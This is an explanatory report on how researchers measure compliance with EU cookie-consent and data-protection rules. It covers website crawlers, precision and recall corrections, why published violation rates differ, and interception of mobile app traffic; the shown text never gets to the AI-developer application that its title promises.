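# Measuring real compliance with AI safety rules: methods tested on the GDPR and their use on frontier AI developers

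## What the GDPR requires and what a compliance rate means

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it became enforceable in 2018. It binds companies, public bodies and other organisations that decide why and how to process such data. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, applies alongside it and contains the rule on cookies, the small files a website stores in a visitor's browser.

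Both laws are in force, but outsiders have no right to inspect a company to see whether it obeys them. Researchers have therefore used software to visit websites, intercepted the traffic of phone apps, asked companies for copies of personal data and analysed regulators' decisions. The EU's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, now impose binding safety rules on the developers of the most capable AI models. Anyone who wants to check compliance with those rules from outside can learn from the years researchers have spent studying compliance with the GDPR, and from their mistakes.

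An invented online bookshop in Ghent helps to distinguish the duties. It has customers in Belgium and France, a shopping basket, and an advertising banner that an outside firm supplies.

### The duties that researchers have tested

Researchers have studied cookie consent extensively. Under Article 5(3) of the European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), a website may store information on a visitor's device, or read information already there, only if the visitor has been clearly told why and has agreed. The rule exempts cookies used only to carry a communication over the network, and cookies strictly necessary for a service that the visitor has explicitly requested. So the bookshop can remember what is in a visitor's basket without asking for consent. The advertising firm's cookie, which recognises the same visitor on other sites, needs consent. It is a tracking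 cookie, meaning one used for advertising or analytics (measuring what visitors do on a site), and EU law generally requires consent for both uses.

*A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that ePrivacy law uses the GDPR's definition of consent. Article 4(11) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and to be expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. A pre-ticked box fails because a visitor who leaves it alone has done nothing, and Global Compliance News (2020) notes that a slider already switched to "on" also fails. Consent is not informed if the banner mentions only "a better experience" while an advertising firm builds a profile of the visitor.

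The right of access works differently, because an individual has to make a request. Under Article 15, a customer may ask the bookshop whether it processes data about her. If it does, she may have a copy of the data, along with the purposes, the recipients, where possible the planned storage period and, if the shop got the data from someone else, any available information on the source. The shop has one month to respond. It may take two more if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary, but only if it tells her so, with reasons, within the first month. A reply on day 40 is therefore late unless the shop validly extended the deadline, so a study that only counts days will misjudge some cases. If the shop holds no data about her, it should still tell her so, according to guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the national regulators.

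Articles 13 and 14 require the bookshop to inform the customer whether or not she asks. When it collects her address from her, it must tell her at that time who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal basis, who will receive the data, how long it will keep them and how she can complain. If it buys her address from a list broker instead, it has at most a month to inform her and must also name the source. Websites usually put all this in a privacy policy, so it is easy to check whether the required statements are there but hard to check whether they are true.

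Data protection authorities, independent public bodies that each member state sets up, enforce the GDPR. When a company operates across borders, the authority in its home country takes the lead, an arrangement known as the "one-stop shop". JD Supra's *EU Cookie Banners* explains that this arrangement does not cover the ePrivacy rules, which each country writes into its own law. Those rules govern the placing of the cookie, and the GDPR governs what happens to the data afterwards. Authorities sometimes disagree about the same banner. Nouwens and colleagues give the example of a visitor who closes a banner without choosing, which the French authority regards as a refusal but the Swedish authority does not. The Danish authority objects to a green "accept" button as an improper nudge, while few others have expressed a view on colours.

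The rules may also change. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position on changes to the EU's data protection and privacy rules, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and nothing changes until Parliament and the Council agree. If they change the cookie rule, compliance rates from before and after will refer to different duties.

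### From a duty to a rate

A compliance rate is the number of organisations that an investigator finds to be meeting a duty, divided by the number the duty applies to. Both numbers depend on the investigator's choices.

The denominator of a compliance rate should include every organisation under the duty and no others. The Ghent bookshop counts because it operates from the EU. A bookshop in Boston counts only if it offers its goods to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Having a website that people in Ghent can open is not enough. Software that visits thousands of sites cannot judge a seller's intentions, so researchers use lists of popular sites instead. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) used the sites most popular with Chrome users in 15 countries. Nouwens and colleagues used popular sites with national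 domain endings such as .be. If the Ghent bookshop has a .com address, it can appear only in the first list.

The numerator of a compliance rate depends on how strictly the investigator reads the duty. In August and September 2024, Nouwens and colleagues collected data from 254,148 sites in 31 countries and found a consent notice on 169,901 of them. They classed 15% of the notices as minimally compliant, meaning that the first screen had accept and reject options of equal visual prominence, plus either a settings option or individual controls with nothing pre-ticked. If they had required only the reject option, the rate would have been 45%. They also counted options labelled "accept necessary" or something similar as reject options. These made up 27% of the reject options, and excluding them would lower the 45% to about a third. The calculation leaves out sites without a notice, which is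 sensible because some of them set no tracking cookies and need no notice, while others track visitors without telling them.

These features are measurable proxies for legal duties. The reject button, for example, stands in for the requirement that the visitor agree freely, which nobody can measure directly. How good a proxy it is depends on whether regulators treat a missing button as a breach. The national authorities set out their positions in the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the Cookie Banner Taskforce* (2023). According to the law firm Reed Smith, most of them considered a banner without a refusal option an infringement, but a few did not, because Article 5(3) never mentions one. If the Ghent shop's banner lacks the button, then, a researcher has found a potential violation, meaning an apparent breach that no regulator or court has confirmed. Bouhoula and colleagues give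 the same warning about their own results. Someone has to inspect each case by hand before a court or an authority could act on it.

Software also makes plain mistakes. To count them, a study needs ground truth, facts that the investigator already knows and can compare with the tool's output. Bouhoula and colleagues got theirs by examining 500 randomly chosen sites by hand. On 164 of these they found the missing-reject-button violation. Their software flagged 117 sites, 107 of them correctly and 10 wrongly. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true violations, and recall is the share of true violations that the tool flags:

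$$\text{precision} = \frac{107}{107 + 10} = 91.5\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{107}{164} = 65.2\%$$

If the software flags the Ghent bookshop's site, the odds are better than ten to one that the site really has the problem. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the site is free of it, because the software missed 57 of the 164 sites that had the problem. The false alarms were too few to offset the missed sites, so the software's total of 117 understates the true number by more than a quarter.

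The team accepted this deliberately by flagging a missing reject button only where the software had also found an accept button. Without that condition, recall would have risen to 88.2% and precision would have fallen to 85.6%. The cautious setting suits a regulator deciding whom to investigate, or a researcher who wants to avoid false accusations. It is much less suitable for estimating how many sites break the law, unless someone corrects for the violations it misses.

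The error ran the other way for missing notices, which the software overcounted. Precision was 78.1%, mainly because the software failed to detect notices that were there, and recall was 94.3%. The software found no notice on 32.0% of sites with tracking cookies, and Bouhoula and colleagues lowered this to 25.0% to allow for false alarms. Dividing by recall as well, to allow for violations the software missed, gives about 26.5%.

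### Existence, content and conduct

An investigator could test the Ghent bookshop's site in three ways. She could check whether the banner has a reject button (existence), whether it names advertising among its purposes (content), or whether the advertising firm's cookie is in her browser after she clicks "reject" and browses a few pages (conduct). The shop can pass the first two tests and fail the third.

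Bouhoula and colleagues ran all three on a list of sites from March 2023. Of the notices with an accept button, 56.7% had no reject button. Of the sites with a notice, 26.1% used tracking cookies without declaring an analytics or advertising purpose in the notice's opening text. That figure fell to 20.5% once the software read the deeper layers. Of the 16,231 sites that offered a reject button, 65.4% still had tracking cookies after the software clicked it.

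Popular sites do better than less popular ones when the test is whether a site shows a cookie notice, but worse when the test is whether its reject button works. Among sites that used tracking cookies, 24.4% of those in their country's top 1,000 had no notice, against 55.8% in the least popular group, which reached down to rank 500,000. Among sites with a reject button, 70.1% of the top group ignored a rejection, against 57.2% of the least popular group.

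Conduct also has to be measured by proxy, and the choice of proxy can affect the result more than anything else. In a study published in 2020, Matte and colleagues reported that 5% of sites using an advertising-industry consent standard ignored a refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues later tested sites using the same standard and found that 81.9% did. The crawls were some years apart, and the mix of sites using the standard may have changed. As their main explanation, however, Bouhoula and colleagues suggest that the methods differed. Matte's group examined how the site recorded the visitor's choice, while they examined which cookies the browser actually received. A site can record a refusal correctly and still track the visitor, so the 5% is better read as a finding about consent records than about tracking.

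Ground truth is also harder to obtain when a study measures what a website does after a click, rather than which buttons it shows. Nouwens and colleagues could check their software against 3,100 screenshots, which show whether a button exists but not what happens when someone clicks it. To study that, Bouhoula and colleagues needed to know the purpose of each cookie. They relied on two public databases that, according to the researchers, lean towards classifying cookies as necessary. Some of their software's apparent false alarms may therefore have been real violations.

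The same split applies to the other duties. The bookshop may answer an access request within the month, include every item on Article 15's list, and still leave out half of the data it holds. The customer can notice the omission only if she already knows about something in the shop's files, such as an order she placed. The shop's privacy policy may name the other recipients of her data but leave out the one that buys it. Cookies are easier to check because they are stored in the visitor's own browser, where anyone can count them. But the advertising firm then uses her profile on its own servers, where she can't see what it does.

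## Crawling websites to test cookie consent

Researchers test cookie consent with a crawler, a program that opens one web page after another and records what each one does. Bouhoula and colleagues, whose rates appear in the previous section, built a crawler that covers every step from the consent notice to the cookies a site sets. Most earlier crawlers stopped at the notice or worked only on notices from a few suppliers, which is one reason published rates for the same duty differ so widely.

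### How the crawler reaches a verdict

The team began with 97,090 sites, taken from lists of the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 15 countries in March 2023. They connected through German internet addresses so that sites would treat the crawler as a visitor from the EU. About 7% of the sites dropped out because the software could not identify their language or did not support it. The team left out Greek because their translation program turned "Accept all cookies" into "Cookie policy". The crawl succeeded on 85,443 sites. One desktop computer handled about 300 sites an hour, so the full list takes roughly two weeks.

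On each site the crawler first looks for a notice. It collects every page element that appears on a public list ad blockers use to hide cookie notices, and every element that the page draws on top of other content. It keeps only elements that contain the word "cookie" in a sentence with a verb, which excludes the "cookie policy" links in many sites' footers. On the 500 sites that the team checked by hand, everything the crawler identified as a notice was one, but it found only 86.9% of the notices. An older method that used only the ad blockers' list and the word "cookie" found 48.1% on the same sites.

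Next, the crawler works out what the buttons do. Suppose the Ghent bookshop's banner offers "Accept all" and "Manage preferences". A small language model, which the team trained on 2,353 button texts from British sites, sorts each text into one of six groups: accept, reject, close, save, settings or other. It was right 95.1% of the time. As a safeguard, the crawler treats a button as a consent choice only if the notice disappears after a click. "Manage preferences" opens a second layer, which the crawler also searches, but it goes no deeper.

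The crawler then tries each choice on a separate visit, clearing the old cookies first. It makes up to five visits, one each to accept cookies, reject them, close the notice, save the default settings, and leave the notice alone. On every visit it opens several other pages on the site and scrolls to the bottom of them. This takes longer, but many cookies are set only when a visitor browses the site. In an earlier study that the team cites, browsing raised the number of cookies detected by 36%.

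Two more models interpret what the crawler has collected. One marks the sentences in a notice that mention analytics or advertising. Its accuracy of 97.6% slightly overstates its performance, because only 163 of the 1,171 training sentences mention those purposes, and a program that marked none of them would have been 86% accurate. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ignores sentences correctly left unmarked, was 95.1%.

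The other model sorts cookies into those that need consent and those that do not, using features such as a cookie's name, its lifetime and how random its content looks. It was trained on cookies already labelled by consent management platforms, which are companies that supply websites with ready-made cookie notices. Its classifications therefore partly reflect the industry's own views about which cookies count as tracking.

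A single misclassified cookie could make an innocent site look guilty, so the team counts a site as tracking its visitors only if the model finds at least two tracking cookies. In a test on 3,000 sites, this gave a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 91.8%. A threshold of one cookie would have raised recall to 98.4% but lowered precision to 96.6%, and a threshold of three would have cut recall to 79.0%. The team wanted a dependable lower bound and accepted that it would miss some offenders, so the Ghent bookshop passes every test if its advertising firm sets just one cookie.

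A decision tree combines the results. If a site has tracking cookies but no notice, the crawler records a missing notice. If there is a notice, the crawler checks whether an accept button has a matching reject button, whether tracking cookies are set before any click or despite a refusal, and whether the text discloses analytics or advertising. The table gives the results, with the precision and recall from the 500-site check.

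| Potential violation | Sites tested | Share flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking cookies but no notice | 64,828 | 32.0% | 78.1% | 94.3% |
| Accept button but no reject button | 33,431 | 56.7% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| Tracking before any click | 48,843 | 73.4% | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| Tracking after "reject" | 16,231 | 65.4% | 90.7% | 62.8% |
| Tracking after the visitor closes the notice | 4,974 | 77.5% | 94.7% | 58.1% |
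| Tracking after "save" with the defaults untouched | 12,951 | 69.0% | 91.1% | 66.1% |
| Tracking purpose absent from the notice's opening text | 48,843 | 26.1% | 97.5% | 90.6% |

Most rows have their own denominator, and so does the study's headline figure, which is that 72.2% of the 85,443 crawled sites had at least one potential violation. That denominator includes sites that set no tracking cookies and so didn't need to ask for consent. Every violation in the decision tree requires tracking cookies, so one could also divide by the 64,828 sites where the crawler found them, which would raise the share to about 95%. Both figures are valid, but the first covers all crawled sites and the second only those with tracking cookies. False alarms from several tests add up in both, and the team gives no precision for the combined figure.

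### Popular sites and broken buttons

Popular sites show a notice more often than less popular ones, but they also ignore refusals more often. The other tests likewise found that popular sites had better notices but were more likely to track visitors before any click. Among notices with an accept button, 54.6% in the most popular group lacked a reject button, compared with 63.8% in the least popular. The opening text left out a tracking purpose on 16.4% of the most popular sites and 35.0% of the least popular. But 75.7% of the most popular sites tracked visitors before any click, compared with 68.2% of the least popular.

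Bouhoula and colleagues describe this as a façade of compliance. It may be, but the two-cookie threshold could also explain part of it. Popular sites probably work with more advertising firms, and a site with twenty tracking cookies is more likely than a site with two to keep a couple after a user refuses consent. The crawl cannot separate the two explanations.

A crawl also can't show intent. The team believes that ignored refusals come from a mixture of ignorance and malice, and only 16.2% of the sites relied on "legitimate interest", a ground on which the GDPR sometimes allows processing without consent. (The EU's regulators have said that it does not replace consent for tracking cookies.) *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (Tang, Bui and Shin, 2025) provides better evidence about causes. The researchers read the installation instructions of two large platforms, OneTrust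 and Cookiebot. A site's developer has to label each outside script with a category and load the platform's own script before all the others. If the developer forgets to label a script, it runs whatever the visitor clicks. When the researchers rejected performance cookies on the *Scientific American* website, they still received Google Analytics cookies.

A button that doesn't work affects the visitor in the same way whether the fault is accidental or deliberate, but regulators generally impose larger fines for deliberate infringements.

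### Correcting the count

The corrected rate for missing notices in the previous section came from two steps, and the raw counts show what each assumes. The crawler flagged 20,737 of the 64,828 sites with tracking cookies. In the hand check 78.1% of such flags were right, which leaves about 16,200 real cases. The crawler finds 94.3% of real cases, so the 16,200 should be 94.3% of the true total:

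$$\frac{20{,}737 \times 0.781}{64{,}828} = 25.0\% \qquad\qquad \frac{20{,}737 \times 0.781}{64{,}828 \times 0.943} = 26.5\%$$

The precision figure is based on only about a hundred flagged sites in the hand check. Sampling error in that figure alone could put the final result between about 24% and 29%.

Dividing by recall is also questionable because it assumes that the missed cases are in the denominator, among the sites the crawler counted as fine. In the hand check, the crawler never reported a notice that did not exist, so the sites without notices that it missed were presumably ones whose tracking cookies it had failed to recognise. Those sites are missing from the denominator of 64,828 as well as from the count of violations. Recall is so high here that dividing by it changes little, and the answer is between 25.0% and 26.5% either way.

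With ignored refusals it matters a great deal. The same arithmetic gives

$$\frac{65.4\% \times 0.907}{0.628} = 94.5\%,$$

which would mean that almost no reject button in Europe works. The trouble is that a site enters this test only if the crawler has found its reject button. When the crawler overlooks the button, the site disappears from the numerator and the denominator together.

Suppose 100 sites have a reject button and 60 of them ignore clicks on it. The crawler finds the button on 65 of the 100 sites, and 39 of those 65 ignore the click. Recall is only 39 out of 60, or 65%, but the measured rate is 39 out of 65, or 60%, which matches the true rate. Dividing the measured rate by recall would wrongly raise it to 92%.

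It is safer to correct only for false alarms, which lowers the estimate from 65.4% to 59.3%. This assumes that sites with overlooked buttons behave like the rest. Nobody has checked that, and sites with unusual home-made notices may well behave differently. The estimate also misses some violations, because sites that keep a single tracking cookie after a refusal stay in the denominator and count as compliant. The 90.7% precision comes from 54 flagged sites, 49 of them correctly flagged, so the decimal place means very little and about six in ten is a fair reading.

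### Why studies of the same duty disagree

Published rates for ignored refusals run from 5% to 86%. The table sets them side by side.

| Study | Sites tested | What counts as ignoring a refusal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matte and colleagues, September 2019 | 508 using the advertising industry's consent standard | The stored record shows consent to all five purposes | 5.3% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues, 2023 list | 2,548 using the same standard | At least two tracking cookies | 81.9% |
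| Bouhoula and colleagues, 2023 list | 2,323 using Cookiebot | At least two tracking cookies | 55.2% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues, 2023 list | All 16,231 with a reject button | At least two tracking cookies | 65.4% |
| Tang and colleagues, October 2024, seen from Ireland | OneTrust and Cookiebot sites, 1,312 across all regions | One rejected cookie with likely personal data, in any of ten crawls | 86.1% |

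The lowest figure comes from *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019). The paper examines a standard that IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, published in 2018 to let websites pass visitors' choices on to advertisers. A notice that follows the standard stores a short code in the browser. The code lists the companies that may use the visitor's data and which of five purposes the visitor has accepted. The researchers found 1,426 sites that used the standard among 22,949 European sites. They picked 560 in languages they spoke, refused consent by hand wherever they could, and read the stored code.

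Of the 508 sites where the researchers could refuse consent, 27 recorded consent to all five purposes anyway. Another 34 recorded consent to between one and four. The researchers left those 34 out because a company might claim a legal ground other than consent for some purposes. Counting them would have raised the rate from 5.3% to 12.0%.

The step from stored records to actual cookies, which separates the first two rows of the table, makes a far larger difference. Bouhoula and colleagues found a similar gap for tracking before any choice, with 10% in the older study and 85.6% in their repetition. Some of this could be real change. They suggest, for instance, that several platforms dropped the standard after the Belgian authority challenged it, leaving the less cautious ones. But Matte and colleagues had already noticed in 2019 that requests to known trackers increased after visitors refused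 as well as after they accepted, which fits the simpler explanation that the gap comes from the change in what was measured.

The three middle rows of the table can be compared because they apply the same method to different sites. Cookiebot's customers ignored 55.2% of refusals, sites using the industry standard ignored 81.9%, and the general sample fell in between. A study confined to one supplier therefore measures compliance only among that supplier's customers. Several early studies were limited in this way because a crawler written for one kind of notice is much easier to build.

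The result of a single study can be reported as two different rates. Bollinger and colleagues published a crawl of about 30,000 sites in 2022, but they could test whether sites respected refusals only on the roughly 9,600 that used Cookiebot. Bouhoula and colleagues report the study's violation rate as 66.4%, and Tang and colleagues report it as 21.3%. The figures are consistent if the first is a share of the sites that could be tested and the second is a share of the whole sample. A reader who saw only the 21.3% would think violations were about a third as common as they were among the sites tested.

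### The same sites seen from eight places

Tang and colleagues studied whether a site behaves differently depending on the visitor's location. Their tool, ConsentChk, works on notices from OneTrust (including its sister product CookiePro) and Cookiebot, because these publish a list of the cookies a site uses and the category of each, so a classifier doesn't have to guess a cookie's purpose. ConsentChk rejects every category it can, browses the site, and checks each cookie the browser sends against the list.

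This can reveal three problems with a cookie. If it belongs to a category the visitor rejected, the site has ignored the refusal. If it is missing from the list, it is undeclared, and the visitor never had a chance to refuse it. If it appears in both a rejected and an accepted category, the notice is contradictory. In October 2024, the researchers crawled English-language sites ten times from each of eight places: Ireland, the UK, California, Michigan, Canada, South Africa, Singapore and Australia. Most of their counts include only cookies that seemed to hold personal information, such as a tracking number or a location.

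In crawls from Ireland, 86.1% of sites ignored at least one refusal and 90.2% set at least one undeclared cookie. These rates are higher than Bouhoula's partly because one cookie is enough to count as a violation, whereas Bouhoula's team required two, and because a site that commits a violation once in ten crawls counts the same as one that does so every time. When the researchers repeated the test by hand on 40 of the flagged sites, they confirmed 92.1% of the cookies that the tool had reported as set despite a refusal. They did not measure how many violations the tool misses.

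The share of sites that ignored refusals varied little by region, from 80.7% for visits from Australia to 88.4% for visits from California, though the two places have quite different laws. The number of cookies varied much more. The average site set about 9 cookies from outside companies when the visitor appeared to be in Ireland and about 29 when the visitor appeared to be in Michigan, which has no comparable privacy law. Grading each site only as pass or fail hides this difference, because a site with one stray cookie and a site with thirty both fail.

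A cookie can count as an ignored refusal only if the site has declared it. European sites declare more of their cookies, so more of their lapses are counted as ignored refusals and fewer as undeclared cookies. A site that declares more of its cookies but changes nothing else can therefore look worse on the first measure and better on the second.

The researchers also conclude that violations seem to be increasing, but their comparison of overall rates with earlier studies is too weak to support a trend. In Ireland, 96.2% of sites had at least one violation, against 94.7% in Bollinger's study. As the researchers acknowledge, ten crawls catch violations that one crawl would miss, and that alone could account for a percentage point or two.

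### What "15% compliant" means

Nouwens and colleagues instead chose broader coverage over testing how sites behave. Their scraper never clicks anything, so it cannot show what the buttons do. It opens a site, waits ten seconds, moves the mouse a little because some notices appear only when they detect a visitor, and records the first screen of the notice. It recognises buttons by comparing their text with 4,081 phrases that the team collected from popular sites across the 31 countries. This method proved more accurate than Bouhoula's language model and works in nearly thirty languages.

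The team found that 15% of 169,901 notices were minimally compliant, meaning that they met the conditions given in the previous section: equally prominent accept and reject options, nothing pre-ticked, and some way to choose among purposes. A settings button was enough to meet the last condition, because the team assumed that it led to real choices. The most common failure was a missing reject button (56%). In addition, 30% offered no choice among purposes, 24% had a reject option that was harder to see than the accept option, and 3% had pre-ticked purposes. Many notices failed more than one condition.

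The prominence condition is the least reliable of these. The scraper scores each button on features such as colour, contrast and border, and treats two buttons as equal if their scores differ by less than 0.5. The team chose the weights based on what they believed catches the eye, and picked the cut-off after looking at pairs of buttons on either side of it. They found the results reasonable but did not test them on users. The detection of pre-ticked boxes had an F1 score of only 0.67, mainly because it missed real cases, so the true share is probably above 3%.

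The definition does not cover the second screen of a notice, the chance to withdraw consent later, tracking before the visitor answers, whether the information makes sense to a reader, or whether the reject button works. The team therefore treats 15% as a maximum. Bouhoula found that about six in ten reject buttons fail. If sites with well-designed notices ignore refusals as often as other sites do, around 6% of notices would both meet the definition and have a working reject button. This is only a rough illustration, because nobody has tested both on one sample.

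Compliance varied from 28% of notices in Spain to 3% in Slovenia. It varied more between suppliers. About two-thirds of notices came from a consent management platform, and the rate was 65% for Shopify's notices, 41% for OneTrust's, 17% for Usercentrics', 8% for CookieYes' and 4% for Osano's. Statistically, the choice of platform explained 17.8% of the variation in compliance, and a site's popularity explained 0.1%. (Guidance from the national regulator explained under 1%.)

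The 17.8% may be too high. The regression appears to cover all the roughly 270,000 addresses on the team's list, including those without any notice. A site with no notice cannot have a compliant one, so some of the platforms' apparent influence may only reflect whether a site has a notice at all. The differences between platforms do not have this problem, and they support the researchers' practical conclusion that a regulator could reach tens of thousands of sites, without opening a case against each, by persuading the three companies that supply a quarter of all notices to change their default designs.

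### Forms that ask for consent

Websites also ask for consent outside cookie notices. A visitor who books a product demonstration or signs up for a newsletter often agrees to marketing in the same form. *Breaking the Illusion* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested such forms with a tool called Cosmic, which uses large language models for tasks that ordinary crawlers handle badly.

Cosmic begins with the site's privacy policy, where a language model looks for purposes that the company says require consent. This determines which forms to count, since a form that relies on another legal ground doesn't have to ask for consent. A second program, also driven by a language model, then clicks through the site until it finds a form for one of those purposes. Cosmic translates the form into a standard description and checks it against fixed logical rules, which the researchers wrote with a legal expert,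 largely from the UK regulator's guidance. The language models can misread a page, but the rules always produce the same result for the same description, which makes it easy to trace the source of a mistake.

The researchers ran Cosmic on 5,823 English-language sites from British internet addresses, and it found about 3,600 forms. It reported a violation on 94.1% of them. This high rate mostly reflects an omission rather than trickery, since 89.6% of the forms did not say that people can withdraw their consent. The next most common problems, failing to name the company responsible and bundling several purposes into one consent, each affected about 12%. Pre-ticked boxes appeared on only 1.4%.

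In a manual check of 150 forms, Cosmic found 98.6% of the violations on average. But that average gives equal weight to seven kinds of violation, and the sample contained only one case each for three of them. The evidence is strong for missing withdrawal information, where Cosmic found 98 of 99 cases, and weak for most of the others. The tool is slow, taking about 20 minutes per site. Like the scraper that Nouwens's team built, it checks only how a site asks for consent, so it cannot show whether a company keeps visitors who refuse off its mailing list.

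Because the test relies on the privacy policy, it covers the forms of a company that truthfully says it needs consent, but may miss those of a company that wrongly claims another legal ground.

### From a flag to a fine

None of these researchers presents their results as proof of a breach. Bouhoula and colleagues want someone to confirm each case by hand. At the average false-alarm rate of 9.4%, a regulator who fined a thousand flagged sites without checking them would wrongly punish nearly a hundred. Matte and colleagues write of "suspected violations" throughout and say that only a court could decide whether the law was broken. Tang and colleagues note that some of the conduct they flag may be lawful, because the GDPR recognises legal grounds for processing data other than consent.

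A crawl is better suited to finding sites for a regulator to check. An official can then confirm a case fairly quickly by opening the site, clicking "reject" and saving a record of the cookies that arrive. This check may not reproduce the crawl's result, because the site may have changed since the crawl or because some cookies arrive only on certain pages. Tang's group gives these two explanations for the cases it could not reproduce.

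The larger risk for future crawls is that sites will adapt to them. Bouhoula and colleagues kept their models private until they published, so they regard their own results as free of evasion, but anyone who repeats the crawl with the published method lacks that protection. A site could keep just one tracking cookie after a refusal to stay under the threshold, or word its buttons so that the language model misclassifies them. It could also recognise the crawler and show it a more compliant page. Nouwens and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both disguised their crawlers as human visitors for this reason, but 1.3% of the sites on Nouwens's list still blocked the crawler. Bouhoula and colleagues suggest that regulators might be able to use a notice designed to fool a detector as evidence that the infringement was intentional.

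### A refusal sent by the browser

Crawling is difficult largely because every site designs its own cookie notice, which the crawler has to find and interpret. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes it proposed in November 2025, would instead let people set their choice once in the browser, which would send it to each site as a machine-readable signal. Sites would have to respect the signal, though the Commission's text exempts media companies. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the package, and they could change or remove the signal.

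If this duty survives, compliance will become much easier to check. A crawler could send the refusal along with its request for the page, without having to find a notice, classify a button or translate anything. In Bouhoula's crawl, only 16,231 of 85,443 sites (19%) had a reject button that the software could find and test. With a signal, the software could test every site that the rule covers. Researchers would still have to remove the exempt media sites from their lists and decide which cookies count as tracking. A site could also accept the signal, set no cookies, and pass the visitor's data to advertisers from its own servers, which a crawler could not detect.

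## Intercepting what mobile apps send

Suppose the Ghent bookshop also offers a phone app. A website crawler cannot test the app, so a researcher has to read the messages it sends as they leave the phone.

### How interception works

A researcher starts with a phone she controls and writes down the details that identify it, such as its serial number, location and advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the phone across apps. She then routes the phone's internet connection through a proxy, a program that records each message before passing it on. Apps encrypt their messages, so the proxy has to pose as the server, decrypt each message and encrypt it again for the real server. The app accepts this only if the phone trusts the proxy's security certificate, and on most current phones she has to remove the manufacturer's restrictions first. Some apps accept only certain certificates,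 a defence called pinning, and she needs another tool to switch it off.

A researcher installs the app, opens it, records its traffic for half a minute or so and searches the recording for her identifiers. If the app has sent her advertising ID to an advertising company before she has touched the screen, it cannot have had her consent. *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) describes this as the typical procedure in large studies, and notes that it leaves out cookies and other data that apps store on the phone.

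The identifiers serve as ground truth. Bouhoula's crawler had to infer what each cookie was for, but searching for a known advertising ID requires no such inference.

### Data sent before anyone has agreed

Nguyen, Backes and colleagues (2021), in *Share First, Ask Later (or Never?)*, tested 86,163 free Android apps collected from the German store in 2020. They opened each app but did not interact with it. They granted every permission it requested, because letting an app read the phone's location is not consent to passing that location to advertisers. They then searched the traffic for twelve kinds of personal data, in plain form and in common encodings.

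A search for known values will miss any code that an app invents for a device. The team compared repeated runs to find such codes. A value that stays the same after the app is reinstalled on one phone, but differs on another phone, may identify the device. It may also describe only the phone's model, so the team ran the app on two phones of the same model and discarded any value that was the same on both. They checked the remaining 2,113 candidates by hand and discarded 412.

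Whether an app needs consent also depends on who receives the data. An app may not need separate consent to send data to a company that only logs errors on the developer's instructions. The team found 209 outside domains that received personal data, 69 of them run by advertising companies. They read those companies' terms with a legal scholar and kept the 45 domains whose owners used the data for their own purposes, which requires consent. They left out companies whose terms were unclear.

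By this test, 24,838 apps sent personal data to advertising companies without consent. That is 34.4% of the 72,274 apps the team could analyse. The others crashed or detected the test. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (Morel, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites the study's rate as 28%, which is the share of all 86,163 apps.

The choice of apps also raises the rate a little. The sample combined 16,163 popular apps with 70,000 less popular ones, but the team chose the less popular ones only from apps that contained a known advertising or tracking library (ready-made code that a developer adds to an app). About 70% of the free apps in the store had one. The team did not filter the popular apps this way, and among them, 33% of those with such a library sent data to advertisers, compared with 21% of those without. If less popular apps follow the same pattern, their true rate was about 31%, not the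 36% the team measured.

*Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2021) ran a similar test on 12,000 Android apps and 12,000 iPhone apps from the British stores. Before anyone touched the screen, 81% of the Android apps and 68% of the iPhone apps had contacted a known tracking company. These rates are much higher than Nguyen's, largely because the test counted any contact with a tracking company. The researchers reason that any connection reveals the phone's internet address, which can count as personal data. Fewer apps had sent the advertising ID itself: 55% on Android and 31% on iPhone. The iPhone figures are out of date, because since 2021 Apple has required apps to ask permission for this kind of tracking.

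The team also examined the apps' code, which shows what an app could do. Facebook's library was in 28% of the Android apps, but only 17% contacted Facebook at launch. Counting libraries would therefore overstate how many apps contact Facebook at launch, though some of the others may do so later.

### What happens after a refusal

Testing whether a "reject" button works requires clicking it. Nguyen, Backes and Stock, in *Freely Given Consent?* (2022), therefore built software that finds an app's consent notice in a screenshot and clicks on it. They ran it on 239,381 Android apps. Of the 32,341 that sent personal data to advertising companies, 30,160 had no notice that the software could find. The software handled only English, so some of these probably had a notice in another language. The other 2,181 had a notice but sent data before the user answered it.

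Only 134 apps kept sending data to advertising companies after a refusal, under 2% of the roughly 7,300 apps whose notices offered some kind of choice. At the time, then, the main problem was that apps sent data without asking for consent, and a study that tested only reject buttons would have missed nearly all of it.

The most recent rates come from traffic that Morel and colleagues recorded between March and May 2025. They found that 576 of 4,482 popular Android apps used the advertising industry's consent standard, which Matte's group had tested on websites. Of those they could test, 55.3% sent the advertising ID to another company before the user had made any choice. The table shows what happened after the user made one.

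| Choice in the consent notice | Sent the advertising ID within 20 seconds of the choice (513 apps) | Sent it within 40 seconds when opened with the choice already stored (550 apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 28.2% | 66.2% |
| Allow only "legitimate interest" purposes | 37.4% | 63.8% |
| Accept everything | 42.3% | 66.7% |

Refusing made a clear difference in the left-hand column but almost none in the right-hand column, where 364 apps sent the ID after a refusal and 367 after full acceptance. This may be because many apps send the ID as soon as they start, before they check the stored choice. A researcher who stopped recording 20 seconds after clicking "reject" would have reported less than half the rate found by one who reopened the app.

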